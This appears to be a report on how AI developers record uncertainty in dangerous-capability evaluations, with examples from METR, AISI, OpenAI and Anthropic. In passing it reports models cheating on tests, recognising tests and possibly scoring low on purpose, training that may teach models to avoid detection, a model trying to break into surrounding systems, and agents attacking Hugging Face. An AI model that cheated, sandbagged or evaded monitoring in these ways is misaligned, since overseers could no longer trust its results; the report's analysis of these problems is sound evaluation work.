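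| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the attempts in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it would have failed if it couldn't cheat, which probably understates its ability. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded anyway. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves no results for several of the long tasks that matter most here. It also raises the upper end of the interval to an implausible 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

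Reporting only the standard result, 11.3 hours with an interval of 5 to 40, would hide the fact that another defensible method gives 71 hours. The interval covers variation in the results under one scoring rule but excludes uncertainty about the rule itself. METR published all three estimates and considers none of them a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. This is a reasonable response to a failed measurement, but the conclusion now depends on different evidence, and the record has to reflect that. Under the NRC's test, the scoring of cheating would be a key assumption if it could change the decision. Nobody can properly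 check whether it could, because OpenAI's threshold doesn't correspond to a particular number of hours.

**Under-elicitation.** AISI's results show that even a generous test can understate what a model can do. AISI let Claude Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in each attempt on the simulated corporate network. The model's progress was still increasing with the token budget at this limit, and AISI expects that it would have continued to improve with more. In a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under this limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

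Other features of the same tests make the models look more dangerous. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for triggering security alerts. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A developer should record the likely direction of each error, as the NRC's approach requires. It shouldn't assume that opposite errors cancel out, because nobody knows how many successes a larger budget would add or how many a good security team would prevent.

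**Contaminated tests.** A test is contaminated if the model has already seen the questions or answers, usually in its training data. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 biology questions correctly, but 20 of the 100 were in its training data and it got all 20 right. It got 50 of the other 80 right, or 62.5%, which is a better estimate of how it would do on new questions. A developer that doesn't know which questions the model had seen can't make this correction.

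Keeping questions out of the training data is not always enough, because a model may find information about the answers during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a related case, on which Anthropic published an incident report in March: while taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was taking that particular test. For tests with internet access, the record should therefore include which sites the model could reach and whether anybody checked its searches for the answers. The developer should also say when the questions were published and, if possible, give the model's score on new ones.

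**Models that recognise tests.** A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that developers could miss dangerous capabilities as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how easy each test is to recognise. A developer could use it to find which of its own tests look least like ordinary use.

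Developers usually measure this awareness by having another AI model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about testing. Anthropic found such remarks in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers can also use small classifiers called probes to look for signs of awareness in its internal activity. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that probes may detect the format of the prompt instead. The paper recommends using several measures together.

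The evidence on whether models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added or removed thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning. In one, this changed how often models took covert actions, while in another it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Models that mention a test tend to behave more safely, but this correlation alone doesn't show that awareness is the cause.

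Developers should record the possible effect anyway, as a simple calculation shows. If a model never misbehaves in 100 test transcripts, the formula for zero successes gives an upper bound of 3.0% on its rate of misbehaviour. Discarding the 9 transcripts in which the model mentions a test raises the bound only to 3.2%. But if the model recognised the test in half the transcripts without mentioning it, and behaved well for that reason, only 50 transcripts are informative and the bound is 5.8%. If it did so in all 100, the results put no limit on its rate of misbehaviour outside the test.

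*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes a less drastic response, an audit that narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. For example, a developer might replace "the model does not deceive users" with "the model did not deceive users in tests that it often recognised as tests".

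Training can make evaluation results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* also describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from models recognising tests. Similarly, METR might worry more if GPT-5.6 Sol's successors misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse problems too.

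### Completeness uncertainty: what nobody examined

NUREG-1855 distinguishes omissions the engineers know about from those they don't. For a known omission, the operator can extend the assessment or show that the missing part is too small to matter. One way to show this is a bounding analysis, which checks that even the worst credible outcome would barely change the result. The operator can also narrow its plans, for instance by leaving fire protection equipment unchanged if it has no assessment of fires.

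In the ransomware example, the model would cause an expected $100 million of damage a year without safeguards, and the developer tolerates $10 million. Suppose tests in English show that the safeguards stop 95% of campaigns, which leaves $5 million. Nobody has tested other languages, which a tenth of the gangs use. If the safeguards stop nothing in those languages, the gangs that use them cause $10 million of damage and the others $4.5 million. The total of $14.5 million is more than the developer tolerates, so it can't dismiss the omission as minor.

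Even this calculation is too optimistic, because the gangs can adapt. Once the other gangs learn that the filters work only in English, they can use a translation program, and the damage could approach the full $100 million. Unlike an analysis of earthquake risk at a plant, a bounding analysis for misuse has to assume that attackers will look for whatever the assessment missed, which makes it much harder to show that an omission doesn't matter. Here the developer could test more languages, or block hacking requests in any language it hasn't tested.

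A skill that a test didn't reach is easy to mistake for one the model lacks. AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment. Mythos Preview didn't complete it in the April tests, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. As AISI pointed out at the time, the attempt therefore revealed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, the newer version completed the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. If a developer had recorded the April result as "cannot attack industrial systems", it would have made this mistake.

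The improvement also came without a new model release, so a record should name later versions that the testers haven't examined. METR also describes its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as limited, since it concentrated on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment. METR considers it impossible for ordinary pre-release testing to confirm that models aren't learning to evade monitoring. Confirming this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

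Engineers can't analyse an omission they haven't thought of. The NRC deals with this through safety margins, several layers of protection, and monitoring after a change. Drouin and colleagues want the monitoring to detect a decline in performance soon enough for the operator to act. AI developers can use the same three measures. But if a developer's safeguards all depend on one classifier, they form only one layer of protection, even if the developer lists several filters. The record can show which safeguards would still work if another failed, and what observation after release would prompt a new evaluation.

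### Safety margins

A safety margin accounts for uncertainty in the decision to clear a model. Without one, the fictional developer clears any model that breaks into fewer than 10 of its 20 networks. A margin lowers that limit to allow for measurement errors and improvements the developer hasn't measured yet. Some developers are now legally required to set such a margin.

The developer could treat the 20 networks as a sample of the small firms a gang might attack, and clear a model only if the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is below 50%. The upper end is 47% for five break-ins and 52% for six, so a model could be cleared with at most five. The first-round score of 8 has an interval from 22% to 61%, so the developer would have needed more evidence under this rule even if no tester had expressed a doubt.

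This allows only for the small sample. The developer might also expect better tools and methods to add two break-ins before its next full test, which reduces the limit from 10 to 8. If it also believes its tests bring out only 80% of the model's ability, the limit falls to 6.4, or 32% of the networks. The top of the interval stays below 32% only if the model breaks into no more than two networks.

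The limit has fallen from ten to two, although each allowance looked reasonable on its own. The main argument against large margins is that they make developers restrict models that are actually safe, and a developer that stacks one cautious assumption on another can lose track of how cautious it has become. The developer should therefore record each allowance separately, so that readers can see that the small number of test networks accounts for much of the reduction. With 200 independent networks, the same rule would clear a model that broke into up to 51 of them, or about 25%, compared with 10% with only 20 networks. Better testing therefore lets the developer use a smaller margin without taking more risk.

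A margin works only if its size reflects the errors it is supposed to cover. Estimating those errors can be difficult, and Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because it had trouble predicting capabilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's highest estimate was more than 20 times its lowest, so a twofold margin on the standard estimate would not have covered the variation caused by the choice of scoring rule. If the model deliberately scores badly, no margin on the test score helps, and the developer needs other evidence, or safeguards that don't depend on the score.

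As with the indicator, the developer should fix these allowances before it sees the result.

### Ways to state confidence

Developers can express confidence in several ways, each of which leaves something out.

| Form | Example for the ransomware model's second test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | The break-in rate is between 48% and 85%, at 95% confidence | Doubts about whether the test measures the risk |
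| Defined probability word | The model has "likely" crossed the threshold, meaning a probability of at least 66% | Anything more exact than a broad range |
| Rating of evidence quality | Low confidence, because all the evidence comes from one set of simulated networks | How probable the conclusion is |

An interval is most useful for quantities that evaluators measured repeatedly. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The range is too wide to read much into the 42 minutes. AISI also states its conditions in words. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the model has 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resemble those in AISI's own collection. Readers can tell from these conditions that the estimate doesn't apply to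 a long attack on a defended company.

Probability words suit judgements that combine many kinds of evidence, but only if the developer defines each word as a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, whereas US intelligence analysts use it for 55% to 80%. Without such ranges, a developer's own staff may sign the same judgement but disagree about what it means.

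Rating the evidence separately from the probability is useful because the same probability can be based on strong or weak evidence. A developer might estimate a 10% chance that its model has crossed a threshold after a year of varied tests, or after asking three experts to guess. One surprising result should change the second estimate much more than the first. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports confidence in its evidence separately from probability for a similar reason. A developer can do the same by stating how much evidence it has, whether the different kinds agree, and which missing result would be most likely to change its estimate.

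People often object that numbers imply more precision than anyone has, and many published scores do. If a model breaks into simulated networks in 5,000 of 10,000 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 49% to 51%, but its success rate against real firms could still be 5% or 90%. The narrow interval can distract readers from the much larger uncertainty about how well the test predicts real attacks. The objection applies even more to estimates of rare disasters, because hardly any data exist to correct them.

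Describing risk in words doesn't remove this uncertainty, though, and an undefined "low" can hide a large disagreement between experts. It is better to give a wide range in round figures and mark them as judgements. When two methods give very different answers, the developer should show both. Drouin and colleagues note that engineers can weight and combine alternative models but rarely do. But averaging METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol would produce a figure that doesn't correspond to any scoring method anyone would defend.

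A developer that records its uncertainty in numbers can also check how good its judgement is. If its experts give each of 50 conclusions a 10% chance of being wrong, about five should turn out to be wrong. If 20 do, the developer has good reason to widen its ranges and margins. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of check, but the experts can make similar estimates about smaller questions, such as whether two more weeks of testing will raise a score above ten.

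## What to record when the evidence is insufficient

After its first round of tests, the fictional developer could truthfully have written "we found no evidence that the model crosses the threshold". A hurried reader could easily take this to mean that the tests had shown the model to be below the threshold, which they could not do because the testers had only two days and basic tools.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

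A clean result is evidence that a capability is absent only to the extent that the tests would have caught it. Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has the capability, and s the probability that the tests catch it if it does. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the probability that a model with a clean result has the capability anyway is:

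p(1 − s) ÷ (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If 200 of 1,000 models have the capability, p is 20%. Tests that catch it 80% of the time miss 40 of the 200. The 800 models without the capability also get clean results, so 40 of the 840 models with clean results have it, or 4.8%. If the tests catch it only 40% of the time, they miss 120, and the share is 120 out of 920, or 13%. If they never catch it, the share stays at 20%. To bring the share below 1%, the tests would have to catch the capability about 96% of the time.

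A record that contains only "no sign of the capability" doesn't show how likely the tests were to detect the capability if the model had it. The record also needs a rough estimate of that probability and the developer's reason for believing it. One way to estimate the probability is to run the same tests on older models that other evidence has shown to have the capability, and calculate the fraction of those models in which the tests detect it. The estimate may be too high for a new model, for example if the new model recognises tests more often and underperforms on them.

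A low score can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of identifying which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0%, while its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. Every task had exactly one right answer, though the models weren't told this, so picking one candidate at random would presumably have scored about 20%. Astra's zero therefore probably reflects its approach to the task more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some interim versions of the model inferred from a label in the test environment that there was only one right answer.

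The same caution applies to tests of behaviour. On 1 September, OpenAI reported on a test that tempted models to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Eight days later, OpenAI added to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That caveat is most useful beside the zero result, so that readers see both.

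### Four responses

A developer with insufficient evidence can treat the threshold as crossed, test further, restrict or delay the release, or proceed and state its reasons. Whichever it chooses, the record needs to state what evidence is missing and why, what default applies in the meantime, who chose it, when it lapses, and what finding would change it. The table shows how the fictional developer might record this after the model's 8 break-ins.

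| Response | What is missing, and why | Default in the meantime | Who chose it | When it lapses | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the threshold as crossed | A test against actively defended networks, which will take three months to build | All the safeguards for a model above the threshold | Head of safety | Review after four months | Repeated failure against defended networks, with full tools and time |
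| Test further | A result with better tools, because the testers had only basic ones | No release, and only the testers may use the model | Head of testing | After a fortnight | 10 or more break-ins count as crossed, 5 or fewer as not crossed |
| Restrict or delay release | Filter results in languages other than English, because no tester speaks them | Release only to 50 security firms whose identity the developer has checked | Chief executive | When the filter tests end, or on 1 March at the latest | Filters that stop at least 90% of campaigns in every language tested |
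| Proceed with stated reasons | Evidence about attacks that last several months, because no test runs that long | General release with ordinary safeguards | Chief executive, after hearing objections | At the next full test, within six months | A real attack that depended on the model |

Treating the threshold as crossed protects people soonest, but the developer may never return to the question, because the safeguards are already in place and nobody is waiting for the answer. Setting a review date makes this less likely. The safeguards should stay until someone decides otherwise, since letting them expire automatically would reward the developer for not testing. Permission to proceed, by contrast, should expire unless someone renews it.

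Further testing helps only if it can catch what the first round missed. If a second, independent round also catches the capability 40% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has it from 13% to about 8%. If the testers use the same basic tools again, the probability stays near 13%. The record should also state what staff may do with the model during testing, because people in the company will want to use it.

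A decision to proceed without sufficient evidence needs the fullest explanation of why the evidence is missing. If the file records only "not tested", readers can't tell whether nobody knows how to do the test or whether it was skipped because it would have delayed the launch by three weeks.

### Precaution in biology: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. These safeguards are meant to stop people using a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop sophisticated criminals stealing it. When Anthropic released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had concluded that ASL-3 was unnecessary but that the next models might well need it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*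 (2025) explains that the company started preparing then, which gave it time to test and refine the safeguards before it needed them.

Anthropic stated its default clearly and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. But it set no date for reaching a conclusion, and in its stated rationale it did not identify the results that left it in doubt or the study that would resolve that doubt. Test results belong in the system card, but Reed and colleagues graded that document and found no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

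It is unclear whether Anthropic's policy required it to apply the higher safeguard standard to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described doing so as erring on the side of caution, which the policy allowed. But the policy also required the higher standard for any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. If that rule applied to Claude Opus 4, the safeguards were compulsory until Anthropic had shown they were unnecessary. A developer should record which rule it is following, because it can drop a voluntary precaution at any time.

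OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can research a question online, operate a web browser and run code. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the system as High anyway. It reasoned that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" and that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold, which directly addresses the problem of ratcheting.

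The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. It scored no higher than earlier models on a virology test and below the median expert on correcting laboratory protocols. Testers from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts thought the system could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

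OpenAI recorded one gap particularly well. During SecureBio's work, the system apparently changed and began to answer after a single short burst of reasoning, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Readers can see that those low scores are weak evidence that the capability is absent. But OpenAI did not explain what would count as definitive evidence, so readers can't tell how far short of it these results fell.

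Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without such safeguards. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence as an example for other developers. OpenAI justified the same precaution in nearly the same words when it released GPT-5.

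The doubt remained more than a year later, in September 2026, when OpenAI compared Astra with indicators set at the level of strong human experts.

| Test | Indicator | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

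OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that refusals can't hide a capability. In the third test, this added 16 correct answers out of 60 questions and moved Astra's score from well below the indicator to well above it. The result depends entirely on how OpenAI counted refusals, and readers know this only because OpenAI published both scores. When any evidence is missing, it is good practice to record the default assumption and the result without it, as OpenAI did.

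OpenAI concluded from these results that it should, as a precaution, treat Astra as High. It thinks two of the tests may have become too easy, and says that laboratory studies of how much models help people "may ultimately change this conclusion". OpenAI therefore identifies the kind of evidence that is missing, but doesn't say what result would be enough or when to expect it. Elsewhere in the same system card, OpenAI wrote that it had determined that Astra reaches the High level in biology. Determining that a model has crossed a threshold is different from deciding to act as though it has, and a record should use one of these conclusions consistently.

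### Precaution in cybersecurity: GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, is the most complete of these cases. OpenAI had placed the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, below the High threshold for cybersecurity but expected models to cross it soon. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why the new model was the first that the company treated as High.

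OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each needed three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill, and earlier models had fallen short on at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, but OpenAI considers this "necessary but not sufficient" for High. For example, the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and stop the model, and they were tidier than real ones. Readers therefore know what the tests couldn't show and why OpenAI took a precaution rather than making a firm determination.

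According to OpenAI, the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to count as High. Yet it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses for consistency, against 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts in 102 and could easily be chance. If CVE-Bench decided the matter, OpenAI had nearly as much reason to doubt its conclusion about the older model. The difference was much larger in the simulated networks, where GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12.

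However, the security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. OpenAI published this result but did not discuss how much weight it gave the finding. Its assessment of the model's capabilities also did not set a date for resolving the uncertainty.

Uncertainty about a higher threshold led to faster action with Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent.

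OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, after several days of tests. It published the definition of the threshold and a list of precautions, and attributed its doubt to strong test results and expert assessments. It did not identify the tests, give any scores or explain what evidence it still needed. A full account could have delayed a useful warning, but one sentence about the missing evidence would have let readers judge whether the later tests supplied it.

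On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold and described its new evidence. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

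The evidence closest to the threshold came from attacks on a real browser and operating system, which OpenAI's experts supervised without giving the model any ideas. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra took over the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. OpenAI reported and corrected the fault, which makes the second result much more convincing than the first.

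This explains how OpenAI moved from doubt to designation, but one step is missing. The threshold requires a model to develop attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI did not explain why one browser and one operating system count as many. Irregular found that Astra could also attack other browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This may be because Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, whereas OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI published Irregular's finding without reconciling it with its own. The gap would be more worrying if OpenAI had cleared the model, but it designated Astra as Critical, which led to stronger safeguards.

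### When precaution pays

A developer can use a simple rule to decide whether to take precautions before it knows if a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the precautions cost C and would avert a loss of L if the model has crossed. If the probability that it has crossed is p, the precautions avert a loss of p × L on average, so they are worth taking when p is greater than C ÷ L.

In the ransomware example, a model above the threshold causes an expected $100 million of damage a year without safeguards, and safeguards that stop 90% of campaigns avert $90 million of it. If the safeguards cost $6 million a year, they are worth their cost when the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 6 ÷ 90, or 6.7%. A clean result from the stronger tests leaves a probability of 4.8%, so the developer can do without the safeguards. If the weaker tests were used, the file would contain the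 same clean result, but the remaining probability would be 13% and the developer should apply the safeguards.

The rule can also show when to test further. At 13%, the developer could spend $1 million on a new, independent test that detects the capability 80% of the time, and apply the safeguards unless the result is clean. This would cost about $4 million on average, including the test, the safeguards when the test triggers them, and the damage when it misses the capability. Applying the safeguards immediately would cost $6 million, so testing first is cheaper as long as nobody outside the developer can use the model during the test and the delay costs little.

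The rule is much less useful when nobody knows the probability or the loss. If the starting probability were 5% instead of 20%, it would be 3% after the weaker tests, below the 6.7% limit, but if it started at 50%, it would be 38%, above the limit. If the loss averted could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion, the limit could be anywhere from 60% to 0.06%. For a disaster that could kill millions of people, the limit is so low that almost any doubt justifies almost any precaution, and the rule no longer distinguishes between models.

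The burden is usually easier to estimate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used by the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, and reports "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of these measures followed from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, so this account overstates the burden caused by the doubt about Astra. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate users' harmless work, including work by people defending computer systems.

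A developer pays most of the cost of a precaution, but other people bear most of any loss that results from skipping it. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore take too few precautions, even if its arithmetic is correct. The record should state whose losses the loss estimate (L) includes, give a range for each number, and note whether the decision would change within that range.

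### The burden of proof

People who disagree about these decisions often disagree about who has to prove what. Suppose the evidence leaves a 13% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The developer can release the model without extra safeguards if critics have to show that it has probably crossed the threshold, but not if the developer has to bring the chance below 5%. Choosing a burden of proof therefore amounts to choosing a probability limit, though developers seldom state it that way.

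The best argument for requiring the developer to show that a model is below the threshold is that poor tests then count against the developer, which gives it a reason to improve them. If a model instead counts as safe until somebody finds evidence of danger, poor tests help the developer because they find less. The developer is also in the best position to gather evidence, because it controls access to the model, and has the most reason to avoid finding evidence of danger, because it earns money from the release.

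The argument against requiring proof that a general-purpose model lacks an ability is that nobody can provide it. There is always another prompt, tool or month of effort to try, as OpenAI acknowledges when it calls its results a lower bound on what a model can do. Requiring complete proof would therefore restrict every capable model indefinitely. Requiring only that the probability of the model having the ability is below some limit avoids this problem, but then the developer has to state the limit.

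The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025 gave no such limits, according to *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, in a series whose authors speak only for themselves.

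Their main criticism is that the companies treated the models' measured capabilities as their actual capabilities. To show this, the critics inserted qualifiers they thought were missing, such as "we believe" in Anthropic's statement that its baseline safeguards were appropriate for its current models. They also found no adequate allowance for tests that wrongly clear a model. For example, OpenAI's framework let the company investigate and overrule an alarming result, but included no way to detect a falsely reassuring one.

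Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate how often their tests err in each direction and how much residual risk they accept, even if the numbers are guesses. They point to NASA, which frequently publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They also raise a question about the phrase "cannot rule out", which, taken literally, applies to every model because no probability is exactly zero. Developers who mean that the probability is above some limit could state the limit.

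Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, so they expect honest estimates to show that continued development is reckless. Readers who disagree can still accept the demand for numerical estimates. The charge that developers ignored the possibility of false reassurance goes too far in Anthropic's case, because its policy required the higher standard in cases of doubt, which makes some allowance for tests that miss risks.

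Developers have acted on doubt in their precautionary decisions since May 2025, which answers part of the criticism. But in all three of OpenAI's cases, the doubt arose because a model was improving or scoring highly. A capable model that scored badly because of a faulty test would have caused no alarm, and Collman and colleagues worry most about this error.

One could reply that developers shouldn't take precautions automatically whenever they are unsure. Besides the cost, people would no longer learn much about a model from hearing that it had been placed above a threshold. If a developer labeled every model with a 13% chance of being "High" as "High", about 87 of every 100 labels would be wrong. Outsiders would learn to ignore the labels, and the developer would have less reason to find out which 13 were right. Some confusion already exists. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling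 on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as though it had.

The point about cost is sound, but it depends on the case. In the ransomware example, a 13% chance that precautions are needed is enough to justify them. Costs may also fall after the first use, because a developer can adapt filters built for one model to the next.

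The loss of information is easier to fix. A developer can publish "crossed" and "treated as crossed" as separate conclusions, give a rough probability for the second, and keep a tally of how its doubts are resolved. OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra's cyber capabilities in 25 days. But when it released Astra, it had been unsure for almost 14 months, over several generations of models, whether its models could help a novice build a biological weapon.

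## Approval and revision, with a worked record

Once the testing and the arguments are over, someone has to approve the decision. Suppose the fictional developer's chief executive releases the ransomware model to security firms only, and a year later her successor wants to lift the restriction. He needs to know who recommended the restriction, who objected, what she expected it to prevent and what finding would justify lifting it, and none of this is in the test scores.

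Manufacturers of medical devices keep fuller records under an ISO standard from 2019, ISO 14971. Ziosi and colleagues drew on it for their memo.

### The medical-device file

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer keeps a risk management file for each device. A reader should be able to trace each hazard through the analysis and evaluation of its risk, the measures that control it, the proof that those measures work, and the risk that remains. The file can consist largely of references to documents stored elsewhere, as long as the trail is complete. The table shows an invented trail for a pump that delivers painkillers into a vein, next to the same trail for the ransomware model.

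| Step | Infusion pump | Ransomware model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A nurse types 50 instead of 5.0 | A gang uses the model to lock firms' files |
| Analysis | How often this is likely to happen, and how badly it would harm a patient | 14 break-ins on 20 networks, and expected damage of $100 million a year |
| Evaluation | Unacceptable under the manufacturer's criteria | Ten times the developer's tolerance |
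| Control | A maximum dose in the pump's software | Malware filters and identity checks |
| Proof that the control works | Tests with doses above the maximum | Tests in English, in which the safeguards stopped 95% of campaigns |
| Residual risk | A dose below the maximum but too high for a small child | $5 million a year, if the safeguards work as well in other languages |

A reviewer who reads down a column will notice if a hazard has no control, or if nobody has tested the control. Either gap is easy to miss in a folder of test reports. Here the reviewer would probably question the last entry for the ransomware model, because no test in the row above it covers other languages.

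The manufacturer first writes a plan that sets its criteria for acceptable risk and names the people with authority to review the work. Before the device goes on sale, these reviewers check that the manufacturer carried out the plan, that the overall residual risk is acceptable, and that the manufacturer has a way to collect information once patients are using the device. The manufacturer then keeps reviewing that information, such as complaints and repair reports. If it finds a hazard it hadn't foreseen, or a risk greater than it estimated, it returns to the risk analysis.

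AI developers can't copy all of this. A pump has one intended use, and its maker can list most of the ways it might hurt a patient. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so a developer can trace only the scenarios it has thought of, but the file works the same way for those.

### Who prepares, reviews and approves

General risk standards make top management accountable for managing risk and assign a separate body to oversee management. Ziosi and colleagues want AI developers to specify who takes part in a risk evaluation and how the views of managers and outside experts affect the decision. They also want developers to list the possible outcomes in advance, such as proceeding, strengthening safeguards, withholding a release or stopping development.

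Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, its subject experts assess the risks and draft each Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and their comments go with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision. They then share the decision, the report and the comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint some of the company's directors.

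The board and the trust have to approve a report themselves only if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. This exception makes sense because a company under pressure will find it convenient to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, so one of the two people whose approval normally suffices may judge whether the board has to approve too. The record should include that judgement and the reason for it, even when the board's approval isn't required.

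OpenAI's framework of April 2025 assigned advice to an internal Safety Advisory Group and the final decision to the company's leadership. A board committee oversaw both, and the board could reverse a decision. Google DeepMind relied on councils, chiefly its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. Its framework of February 2025 named two other councils that might also approve the plan for a model near a threshold. Both companies may have changed these roles since.

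Ziosi and colleagues suggest that some of the variation reflects company structure, since AI is the main product at Anthropic and OpenAI but one of many at Google. At any company, if the approval entry contains only a committee's name, readers can't tell who attended or whether anyone voted against approval. The record should name the people who took part and state when they received the file, because someone who gets 300 pages the evening before a launch can hardly review them before signing.

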